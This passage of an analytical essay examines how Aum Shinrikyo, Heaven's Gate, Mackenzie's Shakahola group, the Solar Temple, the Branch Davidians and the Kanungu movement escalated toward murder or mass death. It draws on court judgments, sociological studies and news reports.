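Two or three nights later Asahara asked five disciples who most needed poa, then named Sakamoto. They were to attack him on his way home from the station. A sixth man joined them because he had won Aum's martial arts tournament. When Sakamoto did not appear, one of the group telephoned Asahara at about 11 p.m., and Asahara told them to go into the apartment and kill the family too. Early on 4 November they killed Sakamoto, his wife and their fourteen-month-old son.

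The order had been expanded from one victim to three during a phone call, and none of the six refused. Four of them had also killed Taguchi. Someone who accepted the argument for killing Taguchi could hardly reject it for a lawyer who threatened Aum far more, although it is hard to see how the argument covered a baby. Aum denied any involvement, and the case stayed unsolved until members confessed in 1995.

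### From a lost election to weapons

Asahara decided in 1989 that Aum needed political power. He and 24 other members stood for parliament in February 1990, and all lost badly. He claimed someone had rigged the count.

In April he called more than twenty leaders to his room. He told them that the election had been a test and had shown that peaceful methods could not save the world. Aum would therefore "poa" people across the globe with a bacterial poison and preserve its own children. He ended by saying that he had chosen the leaders for this plan of salvation. That spring, members drove a truck around Tokyo and sprayed what they believed was the poison. It harmed nobody because they had failed to grow a toxic strain.

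Although this attempt failed, the people in the truck had now agreed to mass murder and tried to commit it, five years before the Tokyo subway attack. They could get used to following such orders without seeing anyone die. The failures also did little to discredit Asahara among the people who knew of them.

The court found that Asahara did not talk of mass killing between about August 1991 and the autumn of 1992. During that time he toured Buddhist sites abroad, appeared on television and lectured at universities. Aum's science team built an airship and leaflet-distributing robots, partly to attract science students, and Aum's recruits in these years included graduate students in chemistry and physics. In November 1992, Asahara told members of the team that they were going to start Vajrayana again. In 1993 they tried to copy a Russian rifle, looked for uranium in Australia and sprayed bacteria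 from the roof of a Tokyo building. The spraying led only to complaints about the smell, but they succeeded in making the nerve gas sarin.

### Matsumoto and the Tokyo subway

Aum also resumed killing individuals. The Japan Times' *Cases Asahara stands accused in* (2003) records that on 30 January 1994 a former member, Kotaro Ochida, broke into an Aum building to rescue a sick woman. Her son had come with him to get her out. According to *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the son to kill Ochida, and he did so while senior disciples held Ochida down.

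On 27 June 1994 disciples released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a dispute over an Aum building. Seven people died at the time, and the ministry now counts eight deaths. Two weeks later members tortured and killed a follower they accused of spying. The court concluded that Asahara knew the man was innocent. Asahara had been telling members that enemies were attacking Aum with poison gas, a threat he had partly made up, and a captured spy made the story more convincing.

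The police did become a real threat to Aum, but only late. Early in 1995 newspapers reported traces of sarin in the soil near Aum's commune at Kamikuishiki. Asahara expected a raid and believed that the Kobe earthquake in January had delayed it. In late February disciples abducted the brother of a wealthy member who had gone into hiding, and he died in captivity. Police soon linked the abduction to Aum. On 18 March, in a limousine, Asahara and three disciples agreed to attack the subway, hoping that a disaster on the scale of the earthquake would stop the raid. Two days later five men released sarin on trains on three lines. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The police still raided Aum on 22 March.

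The court convicted Asahara over 27 deaths. The ministry's later tolls for the two gas attacks raise the total to 29, so older estimates of about 25 are too low.

When the attackers reported back, Asahara told several of them to recite ten thousand times that the dead were lucky to have received poa. Asahara told Kenichi Hirose, one of the five attackers, that he had made the most spiritual progress. Hirose took this as praise for overcoming his fear of bad karma.

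### What ordinary members knew

Five disciples knew about the plan to kill Taguchi, six knew about the plan to kill Sakamoto, and more than twenty knew about the first attempt at mass murder. By 1995, Aum had about 1,100 renunciants and perhaps 10,000 members in Japan. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that even some people in the upper ranks seem not to have known how far the weapons programme went. Prosecutors later brought 189 people to trial, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2004* (2004). Even if all of them were renunciants, they made up about a sixth of that group.

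The doctrine was much less secret than the killings. Asahara preached about poa to ordinary audiences, and by 1994 members were singing songs in praise of sarin. Someone who heard this could take it as religious imagery, especially because poa was also Aum's word for a funeral.

Violence did become normal for ordinary members, but mostly as discipline. In *暑い日* (Hot Day), former member Emiko Watanabe describes escaping five times and spending three months locked in cells and containers, where the heat reached 40 degrees. Two women she met there kept her going. After Aum separated her from them, she ran away through thorn bushes at night, so afraid of hell that she felt no pain. She learned of the murders only after leaving. Her friendships were unusual, as Shimazono and Eate both observe that ties between Aum members were weak because everyone's important relationship was with Asahara. Members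 with doubts therefore had few people to share them with. Aum also gave members recordings to repeat, which described doubts as illusions caused by worldly desire.

Aum's renunciants in general therefore came to accept confinement and brutal training, while an inner circle came to accept murder. Secrecy made the second change easier, since members who would have objected never had the chance. The mass departures after the 1995 confessions suggest that many would have objected, though arrests and public disgrace must account for some of the departures. In Peoples Temple, whole meetings had voted on punishments and rehearsed suicide, whereas Asahara needed only the consent of people he had picked. Two of the three disciples he promoted to a high rank in July 1990 had taken part in both the Taguchi and Sakamoto murders. The court did not call the promotions a reward, but the World Religions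 and Spirituality Project reports that senior disciples competed for his favour and that some suggested people to kill.

### Doctors and scientists on trial

Several of these disciples were highly qualified. Tomomasa Nakagawa, who helped to kill the Sakamotos, was a doctor. Ikuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, had been a senior heart surgeon. Seiichi Endo, who worked on the biological weapons and on sarin, had studied veterinary medicine and medicine as a graduate student. Masami Tsuchiya, whom The National (2021) identifies as Aum's top chemist, made sarin with Endo. Hideo Murai, who led the science team, was stabbed to death in April 1995 before he could give evidence. Their training gave Aum capable weapons makers, but it did not stop these men from obeying.

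The Japanese press often attributed the disciples' obedience to mind control. Reader objects that groups like Aum lose a large share of their recruits soon after they join, which is odd if they can control minds. He thinks that the core disciples sincerely believed in their mission and helped to develop poa because it raised their own status. His best evidence is Nakagawa, who said that he had felt elated when Asahara chose him to kill Sakamoto. Nakagawa took the order to mean that he was now spiritually advanced enough to save people by killing them. His remark is fairly credible, because a defendant looking for mercy would more naturally have spoken of fear. But a disciple could sincerely believe in Asahara and still feel pressure to obey, knowing from Taguchi's death what happened to those who stopped.

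Their testimony about the leader needs more care. Most of the subway attackers confessed in court, while Asahara admitted nothing (Watanabe, 1996). His lawyers argued that disciples had misunderstood his teaching and acted on their own, according to The Japan Times' *Saving best for last, guru verdict done deal* (2004). Each side stood to gain by blaming the other. Disciples, for example, might hope to escape the death penalty if they had only followed orders.

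The judges dealt with this by assessing the parts of each witness's testimony separately. Yoshihiro Inoue, Aum's intelligence chief, had played down his own part in the subway attack and shifted blame to Murai, who was dead, and another man still in hiding. The judges rejected this but believed his account of Asahara's orders. Inoue had followed Asahara for about nine years and at first refused to tell investigators anything about him. He changed his mind after reading that Asahara was blaming the disciples, and later testified in front of him. Endo had also lied about his own role, but his account of the orders matched Inoue's and fitted what other attackers remembered Asahara saying when they returned. The judges added that disciples would hardly have risked Aum's existence without asking their guru.

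This reasoning is persuasive on who gave the orders. It is weaker on why the disciples obeyed, since only they could report their motives and nobody could corroborate them. *The guru's role in murder*, a 2004 editorial in The Japan Times Weekly, complained that the trial had left that question largely unanswered. Researchers also have limited access to what the defendants said because Japanese courts do not release transcripts, according to *A Pivotal Year*, whose writer attended many of the hearings. CNAS (2011), an American research centre, interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders for a study of the weapons programme. Their accounts are a second source, but these leaders also had reasons to present themselves well.

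### Did conflict with outsiders cause the violence?

Reader argues that the causes were mainly internal. In his account, Asahara could not admit that his demands were putting people off, so he blamed the world for rejecting the truth. The first two deaths then left Aum with a secret to protect. Opposition from families and neighbours made the leaders more paranoid, but it added to a process that had already begun.

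Shimazono gives more weight to that opposition. As late as 1988 Aum was planning "Lotus Villages" with their own schools and clinics, but by May 1990 Asahara was talking about nuclear shelters. The dispute with the parents, the press campaign and the election all took place between those dates. That May, a long quarrel also began with residents of Namino, a village where Aum had bought land. Shimazono tentatively attributes the change in outlook to this friction. He was writing in 1995, soon after the police raids, and his account does not include Taguchi's murder, which happened before most of the friction.

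Asahara restarted Aum's weapons programme after hostility towards the group had eased in 1991–92, which suggests that outside hostility did not drive the violence. In October 1990 police had searched Aum's buildings and arrested three leaders over the Namino land. Some work on weapons continued after that but gradually stopped by August 1991. Aum's public image then improved, and several scholars and commentators took its side. Shimazono himself suggests an internal reason for the restart, that with more people leaving the communes and few joining, a dramatic prophecy of the end of the world would restore a sense of purpose. He admits that this is largely conjecture.

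Conflict with outsiders is a much better explanation of whom Aum attacked and when. Sakamoto was a lawyer for members' parents, the Matsumoto judges were hearing a case about Aum's property, and the subway attack was meant to stop a police raid. Fear of exposure also mattered from the start. Asahara hid Majima's death to protect Aum's reputation before Sakamoto or the magazine had taken any interest in the group. The police, though, did not catch the Sakamoto murderers for more than five years. Four of the six killers were among the leaders who heard Asahara's plan for mass murder in April 1990, and one of them, Murai, later ran the weapons programme.

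## Heaven's Gate: gradual change over two decades, 1972–1997

In autumn 1975 Robert Balch, a sociologist at the University of Montana, came across a public meeting in Prescott, Arizona, where 25 people said that a spaceship would soon take them to heaven. *Fieldwork with Bo, Peep and their lost sheep* (Cornwell, 1997) reports that Balch thought of asking to come along and document their last days on Earth. Instead he and a student, David Taylor, posed as recruits and wrote their notes in bathroom stalls.

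Bonnie Nettles, a nurse, and Marshall Applewhite, a former music professor, founded the group after meeting in a Houston hospital in 1972. They believed they were the two witnesses whose death and resurrection the Book of Revelation foretells. They called themselves Bo and Peep, and later Ti and Do. They taught that followers who overcame every human emotion and attachment would change, chemically and biologically, into creatures with indestructible bodies. A UFO would then carry them to the "Next Level", the founders' name for heaven.

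*Seekers and Saucers* (Balch and Taylor, 1977) describes a very loose organisation. Balch and Taylor travelled with the group for seven weeks and later interviewed 31 people who had left. Nettles and Applewhite went into seclusion a month after their most successful meeting, in Oregon, and divided their followers into "families" of about fourteen. They put two spokesmen in charge of each, but most members wanted an equal voice, and within weeks most families had replaced their spokesmen or abolished the post. The families wandered the country, asking for food and petrol at shops and churches, and often did not know where the others were.

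Recruiters did not press anyone. People usually joined after less than six hours' contact with the group and then had to find its camp by themselves. Nine recruits once had four days to reach a post office 800 miles away for directions, and all nine made it to the camp. Older members encouraged newcomers to voice their doubts around the campfire. Each newcomer got a partner, usually of the opposite sex, and was supposed to spend 24 hours a day with that person without sex or even friendship. The friction was meant to show each partner which human habits they still had to overcome.

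Some recruits left good jobs, homes and small children, but many had little to give up. One man gave up his record collection, his tools and his girlfriend, all of which he had given up before. Members were most likely to quit in their first week, because they were lonely or missed their families. Those who left later often said they had learned what they could and it was time to move on. All 31 people Balch and Taylor interviewed called the experience good for their growth. Balch and Taylor rejected the press's talk of mind control.

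### Closing the doors

On 21 April 1976, after a disappointing meeting in Kansas, Nettles announced that the group would take no more recruits. Göransson's *Heaven's Gate I* gives this date in an interview with Mrcody, who joined in September 1975 and left in 1987. He is well informed but far from neutral, since he still believes in the teachings and runs the group's website.

That June everyone gathered in Laramie, Wyoming, where the founders cancelled the event that was supposed to prove them right. They had predicted that enemies would kill them both, and that three and a half days later they would come back to life and a spaceship would collect them. Applewhite later recalled announcing the cancellation to the members with "much embarrassment". The founders said they would understand if people now thought them frauds, and asked everyone to spend a few hours alone deciding whether to stay.

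Life in the group became much stricter that summer. Lalich (2004) writes in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* that half the members or more soon left. The failed prediction had probably driven away people who mainly hoped to board a spaceship, leaving members who were readier to accept years of training. They camped in the Rocky Mountains in summer and in Texas in winter. For a time, members reported to a central post every twelve minutes in case the founders needed something. Rules set the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush. Members discussed each other's lapses in "slippage meetings".

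According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline*, members asked their "check partners" every day whether they had behaved unlike Nettles and Applewhite. They wore nylon anoraks and hoods, and took new names ending in "-ody", which Applewhite said were names for children of the Next Level. They could not watch television, read newspapers or keep ties with the outside world. Mrcody complains that accounts of this period combine exercises from different years, so life at any one time was probably less strange than the full list makes it seem.

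Several of these rules taught members to distrust their own judgment, though none concerned dying. One lesson was called "I could be wrong". In 1987, in Colorado, where the group was living, Mrcody remarked that a newly bought Cadillac with rear-wheel drive might not cope with mountain snow. Other members took this as a sign that he trusted himself too much. Partly because of this remark, he left with a companion after a painful meeting, ending twelve years of membership, although he had not wanted to go. Applewhite soon decided that their departure was a mistake and telephoned for days to get them back.

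Members went to great lengths to follow the rule of celibacy. One woman, Jwnody, discovered soon after joining that she was pregnant. In May 1976 she gave the baby to a commune in Tennessee, and 21 years later she wrote one of the group's farewell statements. In the 1990s the rule led some members to take medication to suppress their sexual urges, and a few men, including Applewhite, to choose castration. The group had increasingly come to see the body as an obstacle.

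### Nettles's death and the borrowed body

Nettles fell ill with cancer in the early 1980s and died in 1985. No spaceship came for her, and her death was hard to reconcile with what she and Applewhite had taught. Balch and Taylor (2002), in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides*, point out that the founders had originally said people could enter heaven only in a living physical body. The founders did expect to die themselves, but they thought enemies would kill them and that they would then be resurrected.

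Applewhite told members that Nettles had left her body behind to reach the Next Level, where she would wait for them. If she could get there without her body, the others presumably could too. Balch told Cornwell in 1997 that her death "was not part of the game plan" and had made the group rethink how it would leave the planet. He was still puzzled about when the idea of suicide took hold.

The group's vocabulary made the new teaching easier to accept. Members called the body a "vehicle" and the mind its "operator". They later came to believe that they, like their leaders, were beings from the Next Level who had taken over human bodies. Lalich thinks this belief may have bound them to the group more than any other. In 1975 members had been trying to transform their bodies so they could take them to heaven, but if the bodies were only borrowed, members could leave them behind.

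Even so, nine years passed between Nettles's death and the first reported discussion of suicide. Göransson's *Heaven's Gate II* describes several stages in between. In the late 1980s Applewhite nearly died of a fever, and he later told members that he could have left his vehicle just by letting go, but that his work on Earth was unfinished. In 1990 or soon after, members fasted for thirteen days to prepare for a spaceship they expected to meet in the desert. In August 1994 they warned in a printed poster that "the shedding of our borrowed human bodies may be required". The next month, in a warehouse in San Clemente, California, Applewhite sat beside an empty chair meant for Nettles and raised the possibility of leaving their bodies on purpose.

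*Our Position Against Suicide*, an undated page on the Heaven's Gate website, mentions the deadly siege at Waco, Texas, so members wrote it in 1993 or later. They still expected to board a spacecraft in their physical bodies, but they had prepared themselves for a "willful exit" if the authorities tried to imprison or torture them. They cited Masada, the fortress where Jewish rebels are said to have killed themselves to escape the Romans, but added that such an exit needed no serious thought for now. They also redefined suicide as turning against the Next Level when it is being offered.

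Members had therefore accepted that they might kill themselves if attacked. In 1997 they killed themselves although nobody was attacking them. As with the twelve people in the house, this was escalation, because a permission meant for extreme circumstances became the starting point for a plan that did not require such circumstances.

Mrcody denies that the teaching changed. He told Göransson that the founders had always known that human bodies were unfit for space travel, so members would have to shed them before or after boarding. He is right that the early teaching promised a new kind of body. But Balch and Taylor, writing twenty years before the 1997 suicides, reported that members were supposed to grow it out of the old one while still alive. Mrcody still promotes the group's teachings, and his version removes a contradiction from them.

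### Who was left

Membership counts come from different people and are partly guesses, especially for 1975, when even the founders kept no record of how many people they had recruited.

| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1975 | Probably about 150, and never more than 200 | Balch and Taylor |
| June 1976 | 89, counted at Laramie | Göransson |
| End of the 1970s | A few dozen | Cornwell |
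| Start of 1994 | 24 | Göransson |
| During 1994 | Up to 50 | Göransson |
| September 1994 | About 40 | Göransson |
| March 1997 | 39 died | World Religions and Spirituality Project |

If the first figure is right, more than five in six of the early members had left by the start of 1994. They left because they were lonely, found celibacy too hard or were impatient for a spaceship to arrive, not over suicide, which nobody had suggested yet. Their departures clearly changed the group, leaving the members who were most devoted to Applewhite and best at following rules. Those traits don't amount to a willingness to die, but they probably contributed to it.

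When Applewhite raised the subject of suicide in September 1994, only one of about forty people left. Earlier departures therefore explain much about who was in the warehouse, but little about why almost everyone there accepted the idea. The longtime members had joined to leave Earth alive, so they must have changed their minds.

At least fifteen of the 39 dead must have joined or rejoined the group after the start of 1994, when it had only 24 members. It resumed recruiting that year, after advertising a "final offer" in *USA Today* and elsewhere in 1993. The ages of the dead fit this, since the youngest was 26 in 1997 and so about five when Nettles closed recruitment. Unless they were returning members, these recruits went from a first meeting to suicide in about three years at most. They did not need two decades of training, though the veterans they joined had already had it. Newcomers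 who expected to leave on a spaceship immediately soon dropped out.

Being able to leave may have made it easier for the remaining members of Heaven's Gate to agree. A member who disliked the new idea could go, and the others no longer had to listen to objections. At Jonestown, by contrast, Christine Miller could not get out, so she stood up and argued with Jones.

### Were they free to go?

In March 1997 the group was living in a rented mansion in Rancho Santa Fe, a wealthy suburb of San Diego. The members died in three groups over three days, and Applewhite was in the last group, which had nine people. Balch and Taylor report that investigators found no signs of a struggle. Those who died later had helped care for the bodies of those who died first. They had a day or two to reconsider, and nobody outside the house knew what was happening, yet they all went through with it.

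The group left two farewell videos. In one, recorded the night before the deaths began, Applewhite says, "It is suicide not to leave." In the other, his followers speak, mostly in pairs, and seem excited to be going. They talk a lot about their struggles with their vehicles. But like the speakers on the Jonestown tapes, they had an audience that expected enthusiasm.

How the group treated people who left is better evidence. When a long-standing member, Swyody, left in the autumn of 1994, the group sent him to stay with Mrcody in Phoenix and telephoned every day to ask how he was. Another member, Rio DiAngelo, left in the final week, saying he had work to do outside. Applewhite's followers let him go and later sent him the videos. Asahara, by contrast, had Taguchi killed for trying to leave Aum. Mrcody says that free will was "always in play", and he seems to be right in the narrow sense that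 no one would have physically stopped a member from leaving.

The barriers to leaving were mostly emotional and religious. Members who left would lose the only family they recognised and perhaps their chance of heaven. Applewhite was seriously ill with heart disease and had told at least some followers that he thought he was dying. They could expect to lose him soon even if they stayed, and he had no successor. One member wrote that once he was gone there would be "nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me". Lalich argues in her theory of "bounded choice" that such members could no longer imagine life outside the group. She suggests that they feared being left alone more than they feared that Applewhite was wrong.

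Two former members also killed themselves later. Wayne Cooke, whose wife had died in the mansion, did so in May 1997, and Chuck Humphrey did so in February 1998. Their deaths show that people could act on the belief after leaving the group. But Göransson describes hundreds of former members across the country, many of them still believers, and only a few killed themselves. Applewhite's presence and the company of other members probably mattered a great deal.

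### No siege and no jungle

Members of Heaven's Gate prepared for a siege, although nobody was besieging them. In 1995 they bought forty acres in New Mexico and built a fortress of old tyres and cement, with a guard tower and a stock of guns. They gave it up after ten months because it was too much work in cold weather, and eventually moved to the suburb where they died. The outside pressure on the group was mainly indifference and ridicule. Television preachers sent back its tapes, and people on the internet reacted badly to its messages. Members took this response as evidence that Earth was beyond saving. Lalich thinks the rejection contributed to their decision to leave Earth, while Mrcody grants only that it may have affected the timing.

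Members also had access to outside news. By 1993 most had skilled jobs, and in 1996 they started a web-design business with outside clients, one of whom found them exceptionally smart and good-humoured. They reportedly listened to *Coast to Coast*, a radio show that spread a rumour about a spacecraft travelling behind the comet Hale-Bopp. The World Religions and Spirituality Project writes that Applewhite believed the rumour, while Mrcody says that the comet was only a marker. In either case, the group was now drawing on outside material for its beliefs.

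The members' isolation was mainly social. They lived in a suburban house full of computers and met clients for work, but formed no friendships. When Mrcody visited his parents in 1987, for the first time in twelve years, another member went along to help "clarify the situation" if things became confusing.

Applewhite hardly needed force. Lalich describes how he and Nettles would announce their own plans and then tell members to decide for themselves, although everyone knew which answer they wanted. This worked slowly, and some of the most important steps depended on events whose timing the group could not control, such as Nettles's cancer, Applewhite's heart disease and the arrival of a comet.

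## Shakahola, the Solar Temple, Waco and Kanungu: cases that test the pattern

The 39 people who died in Rancho Santa Fe were all adults, and nobody would have stopped them from leaving. At Shakahola, a forest near Kenya's coast, followers of the preacher Paul Mackenzie starved. Kenyan courts have so far held him responsible for 314 deaths there, and 190 of the dead were children.

### From banning school to ordering a fast

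Mackenzie, a former taxi driver, founded the Good News International Church in 2003. It had branches in Nairobi and along the coast and drew thousands, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Cult Leader, Assistants Guilty On All Charges Over 191 Starvation Deaths* (2026). Its doctrine forbade education and held that modern medicine was "evil", according to the BBC's *Kenya cult leader who told parents to starve children guilty* (2026).

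Both bans probably made the later orders to starve easier to carry out. Teachers and nurses are the outsiders most likely to notice that a child is getting thin. And parents who had kept a sick child away from a clinic had already put Mackenzie's word above the child's health.

The authorities had known about Mackenzie for years. Police arrested him in 2017 on charges of radicalisation, but a court acquitted him. His church in Malindi closed in 2019, and he moved to Shakahola, where the settlement stood on an 800-acre ranch. *Kenyan cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison for murdering children*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, states that the authorities shut the church, while Mackenzie maintains that he closed it himself. If Reuters is right, outside pressure helped push the group into isolation, although that pressure hardly explains what he told people to do there.

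It is also unclear how soon after the move the deaths began. eNCA's *Kenyan cult leader faces verdict over Shakahola deaths* (2026) dates his second arrest, after two children had starved, to 2019. News reports from 2023 placed that arrest in March 2023, weeks before police found the graves. The manslaughter case covers deaths from January 2021 onwards. If the first deaths were then, they came between one and two years after the move, similar to the sixteen months between Peoples Temple's mass move to Guyana and its end.

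Not everyone followed him into the forest. His son Dan told Reuters that he had stopped believing in "going to heaven" and left the church, and that he later lost his younger brother at Shakahola. Departures like Dan's left Mackenzie with a more obedient group, just as departures from Heaven's Gate had made that group more obedient.

### Who gave the orders

On 19 October 2026 the High Court in Mombasa convicted Mackenzie and 28 others of murdering 190 children and one adult. In April, Gichigi's *Shakahola case* (2026) had reported 31 defendants. One of the other two is probably the settlement's head of security, Amanya, who had already pleaded guilty to all 191 counts. NTV Kenya's *Court declines to recall witness in Shakahola case* (2026) reports that he never testified for the prosecution, and the judge, Diana Kavedza, held that his detailed confession could not establish anyone else's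 guilt.

Kavedza sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years on 6 November. According to the fullest account of her findings, allAfrica's *Paul Mackenzie Sentenced to 200 Years in Prison Over Shakahola Deaths* (2026), she found that Mackenzie had organised the move into the forest and led the meetings at which he directed followers to fast to death, starting with the children. He passed instructions through village elders and presided over the burials, which the group reportedly called weddings. Like Aum's *poa*, the word let members celebrate a killing as a religious event.

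Three weeks later, on 27 November, a different court reached much the same view of Mackenzie's role when the magistrate Alex Ithuku convicted him of the manslaughter of 123 adults. The allAfrica article *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) quotes Ithuku as finding that Mackenzie "gave the directions to fast to death", decided the order in which people would die and sent them to secluded places to fast.

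Prosecutors described this order, with children first, then teenagers, women and men, as a "structured hierarchy of death". Mackenzie was to die last, according to *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian news site. Police arrested him in April 2023 after a rights group alerted them.

Starving the children first bound the parents to the plan. Several of those convicted of murder had made their own children fast, and some had lost more than one. A mother who abandoned the plan after her child's death would have had to admit that the child had died for nothing, but if she continued, she could still expect to meet the child in heaven. One reason Kavedza gave for refusing the death penalty was that some of the convicts saw death as a way to rejoin their children.

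Most of them also still professed the beliefs behind the killings when probation officers interviewed them more than three years after the arrests. Most Aum members, by contrast, left once the group's leaders began to confess. The comparison is rough, because the Kenyan finding covers only people a court had just convicted, and most Aum members had killed nobody. Still, it fits the idea that people who have given up the most find it hardest to change their minds.

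### Did the victims choose?

The defence argued in the murder trial that the victims had fasted voluntarily. In her judgment, Kavedza rejected this because all but one of the victims were children under sixteen (allAfrica, *Court Convicts All 29 Shakahola Accused of Murder*, 2026). She also found that members had used violence against children who resisted the fast or tried to escape. She attributed 183 of the deaths to starvation and the other eight, all of children, to direct violence.

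Responsibility for the adults' deaths is harder to assign. Prosecutors treated the deaths as part of a suicide pact, which under Kenyan law makes the survivors guilty of manslaughter. In bringing that charge, they accepted that many adults had agreed to die. After the verdict, Lawrence Obonyo, a defence lawyer, asked, "Why should one person be held responsible for the individual choices of others?"

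Obonyo's question would carry more weight if each adult had decided alone and could have backed out. But Reuters reports that Mackenzie's accomplices threatened and beat victims to make them follow his orders, and backing out was hard in a settlement with a head of security. As at Jonestown, many adults probably believed in what they were doing and also had good reason to fear refusing. We can't tell from the reports of the verdicts how many were willing.

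The magistrate did consider each defendant's responsibility, convicting 29 people besides Mackenzie, including his wife, Rhoda Mumbua Maweu, and acquitting 60. Prosecutors plan to appeal the acquittals. Redempta Mwikali, a human rights defender, objected that child survivors had described some of those acquitted starving their own children. Mackenzie's lawyers had called the murder case largely circumstantial and reliant on hearsay. Appeals in that case have also begun, so some of these findings may change.

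In a separate terrorism trial, a third court distinguished between belonging to the organisation and spreading its beliefs. allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026) reports that the court convicted Mackenzie and 24 others of organised criminal activity, but only Mackenzie, his wife and seven others of radicalisation. It acquitted 22 people of radicalisation. An inner circle of about nine people fits the pattern in Aum, where five or six disciples knew of the first murders. But at Shakahola, ordinary parents carried out much of the killing, and everyone in the forest could see it.

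The death toll is still uncertain. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights put it at 429 in 2024 and later at 448. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) relays an unconfirmed Kenyan report that the magistrate acquitted Mackenzie over another 115 deaths. The report is plausible, because 191, 123 and 115 add up to 429, the commission's 2024 figure.

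### The graves of 2025

By August 2025, when Mackenzie had been in custody for more than two years, investigators had recovered another 52 bodies at Kwa Bi Nzaro, less than 30 kilometres from Shakahola. Nation's *Prosecution slaps Mackenzie, Temba with crimes against humanity charges* reports that prosecutors have charged him, a self-styled priestess named Sharlyne Temba and four others with killing children there. All six deny the charges.

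Court documents state that Temba and three other suspects lived at Shakahola with their families, fled and later regrouped, and that Temba's husband died in the fasting, as Nation also reports. Detectives quoted in The Standard's *How Makenzi's Kwa Binzaro cult operated in plain sight* say the new group formed in 2024. Temba bought five acres of land, and the group allegedly drew in more than forty followers from six counties and kept them under guard while they fasted.

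If these allegations are true, the practice continued despite a police rescue, the discovery of hundreds of bodies and the leader's imprisonment. Isolation cannot explain why people went to Kwa Bi Nzaro. Five of the six counties are in western Kenya, far from the coast, and the graves at Shakahola were by then very widely known in Kenya. Those who still believed in Mackenzie were presumably the most committed of his thousands of followers.

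But the practice may not have outlasted Mackenzie's leadership. According to court filings described in Nation, he ran meetings by phone from a maximum-security prison and told followers to travel to the area and fast until they died. Prosecutors also cite handwritten notes from his cells about mobile-phone payments, Channel Africa reports. When Jones radioed Peoples Temple members in Georgetown and San Francisco with an order to die, he persuaded only one of them. Mackenzie's calls, if he made them, persuaded more people, perhaps because he had months to repeat them and Temba had a guarded site ready.

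### The Solar Temple, 1994–1997

The Order of the Solar Temple is a better test of whether a practice can outlast its leaders, because the last two groups of members died after the leaders did.

Joseph Di Mambro, a French former jeweller, and Luc Jouret, a Belgian homeopathic doctor, founded the order in Geneva in 1984. It claimed descent from the Knights Templar and had about 440 members at its peak, mostly in Switzerland, France and Quebec. Most members lived in ordinary society, and they included a small-town mayor, a journalist and a manager at a watchmaker. Many were prosperous, and some gave the order large sums.

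At first the leaders taught members to prepare for an ecological catastrophe, and some members moved to Quebec, which they thought would be safe. By the early 1990s Di Mambro was instead talking about a "transit", in which the chosen would leave Earth for a world near the star Sirius. Around the same time his son found out that the visions at the order's ceremonies were stage effects, and told other members. Some left, and some wanted their money back.

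In October 1994, 53 people died in Quebec and Switzerland, including both leaders. Investigators concluded that many were murdered. The murdered included a man who had built the stage effects and told others about them, his wife, and their baby, whom Di Mambro had called the Antichrist. As in Aum, people who could expose the leader were among the first to die.

Sixteen more people, three of them children, died in France in December 1995, and five more died in Quebec in March 1997. These members lived among other people and had a year or more to read about the murders and the faked visions. No living leader told them to make the transit. The belief in a transit could therefore lead to deaths without isolation, control of the news or a founder in charge, though only among a small minority of the remaining members. Dissent could succeed even in that minority. After a first attempt failed in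 1997, a couple's three teenage children persuaded the adults to let them live. Unlike Christine Miller at Jonestown, they had each other's support and faced only a handful of adults.

### Waco, 1993

The Branch Davidians, an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, had lived outside Waco, Texas, for decades before David Koresh took charge in the late 1980s. They believed he alone could explain the seven seals, a series of visions in the Book of Revelation that precede the end of the world.

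In 1989 Koresh announced that all the women in the group, including those already married, were meant for him, and that the other men must be celibate. He had already taken under-age girls as "wives". Marc Breault, a close aide, left over the new teaching and began to campaign against him, but most couples accepted it and stayed. This was a clear escalation of norms, even though the group was not physically closed off. Some members had jobs in the town, and one, a Harvard-trained lawyer, practised there.

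The deaths are a different matter. On 28 February 1993 federal agents raided the building to search for illegal weapons, and four agents and six Davidians died. The FBI then surrounded the building for 51 days. Koresh had long taught that believers would suffer a violent attack before the end, so the raid seemed to prove him right. Unlike Jones, who had to present a lawyer's visit as an assault, Koresh could point to a real one.

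The siege also isolated the group far more than Koresh had. The FBI cut all telephone lines except those to its own negotiators, and later cut the electricity. Still, 35 people came out during those weeks, which suggests that not all members were set on dying. On 14 April Koresh wrote that he would surrender once he had finished a commentary on the seals, but the FBI suspected another delay. On 19 April it pumped in tear gas. A fire broke out, and about 76 people died, including some 25 children.

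John Danforth, a former senator who investigated Waco for the Justice Department, concluded in 2000 that Davidians had lit the fire and killed some of their own people. Some survivors deny this. Even if he was right, nobody can know whether the group would have ended violently without the raid. Waco is therefore good evidence that a leader can change what married couples will accept, but not that such changes lead to mass death by themselves.

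### Kanungu, 2000

The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God grew up among Catholics in south-western Uganda around 1990. Its best-known leaders were Credonia Mwerinde, who reported visions of the Virgin Mary, and Joseph Kibwetere, a respected local Catholic. Members sold their property and gave the movement the money. They lived apart from their spouses, fasted often and communicated mostly by signs, partly to avoid breaking the commandment against false witness. A rule of silence also makes it very hard for members to discover each other's doubts.

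The leaders had taught that the world would end at the close of 1999. When it did not, some members reportedly asked for their property back. The leaders set a new date, and on 17 March 2000 a fire killed several hundred people in the movement's church at Kanungu. Police at first assumed mass suicide, but then found hundreds more bodies buried at other properties. Many of these people had died before the fire. The Jerusalem Post put the total at more than 700 dead.

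The earlier graves are the strongest evidence that the leaders murdered their followers, and former neighbours' reports that someone had nailed the church shut also support this. Some members had said goodbye to relatives or settled their debts in the days before, which may mean they expected to leave the world. But they could have expected the Virgin Mary to take them to heaven without agreeing to die in a fire. Nobody has established whether Kibwetere and Mwerinde died with the others or escaped, and no court has tried anyone for the deaths.

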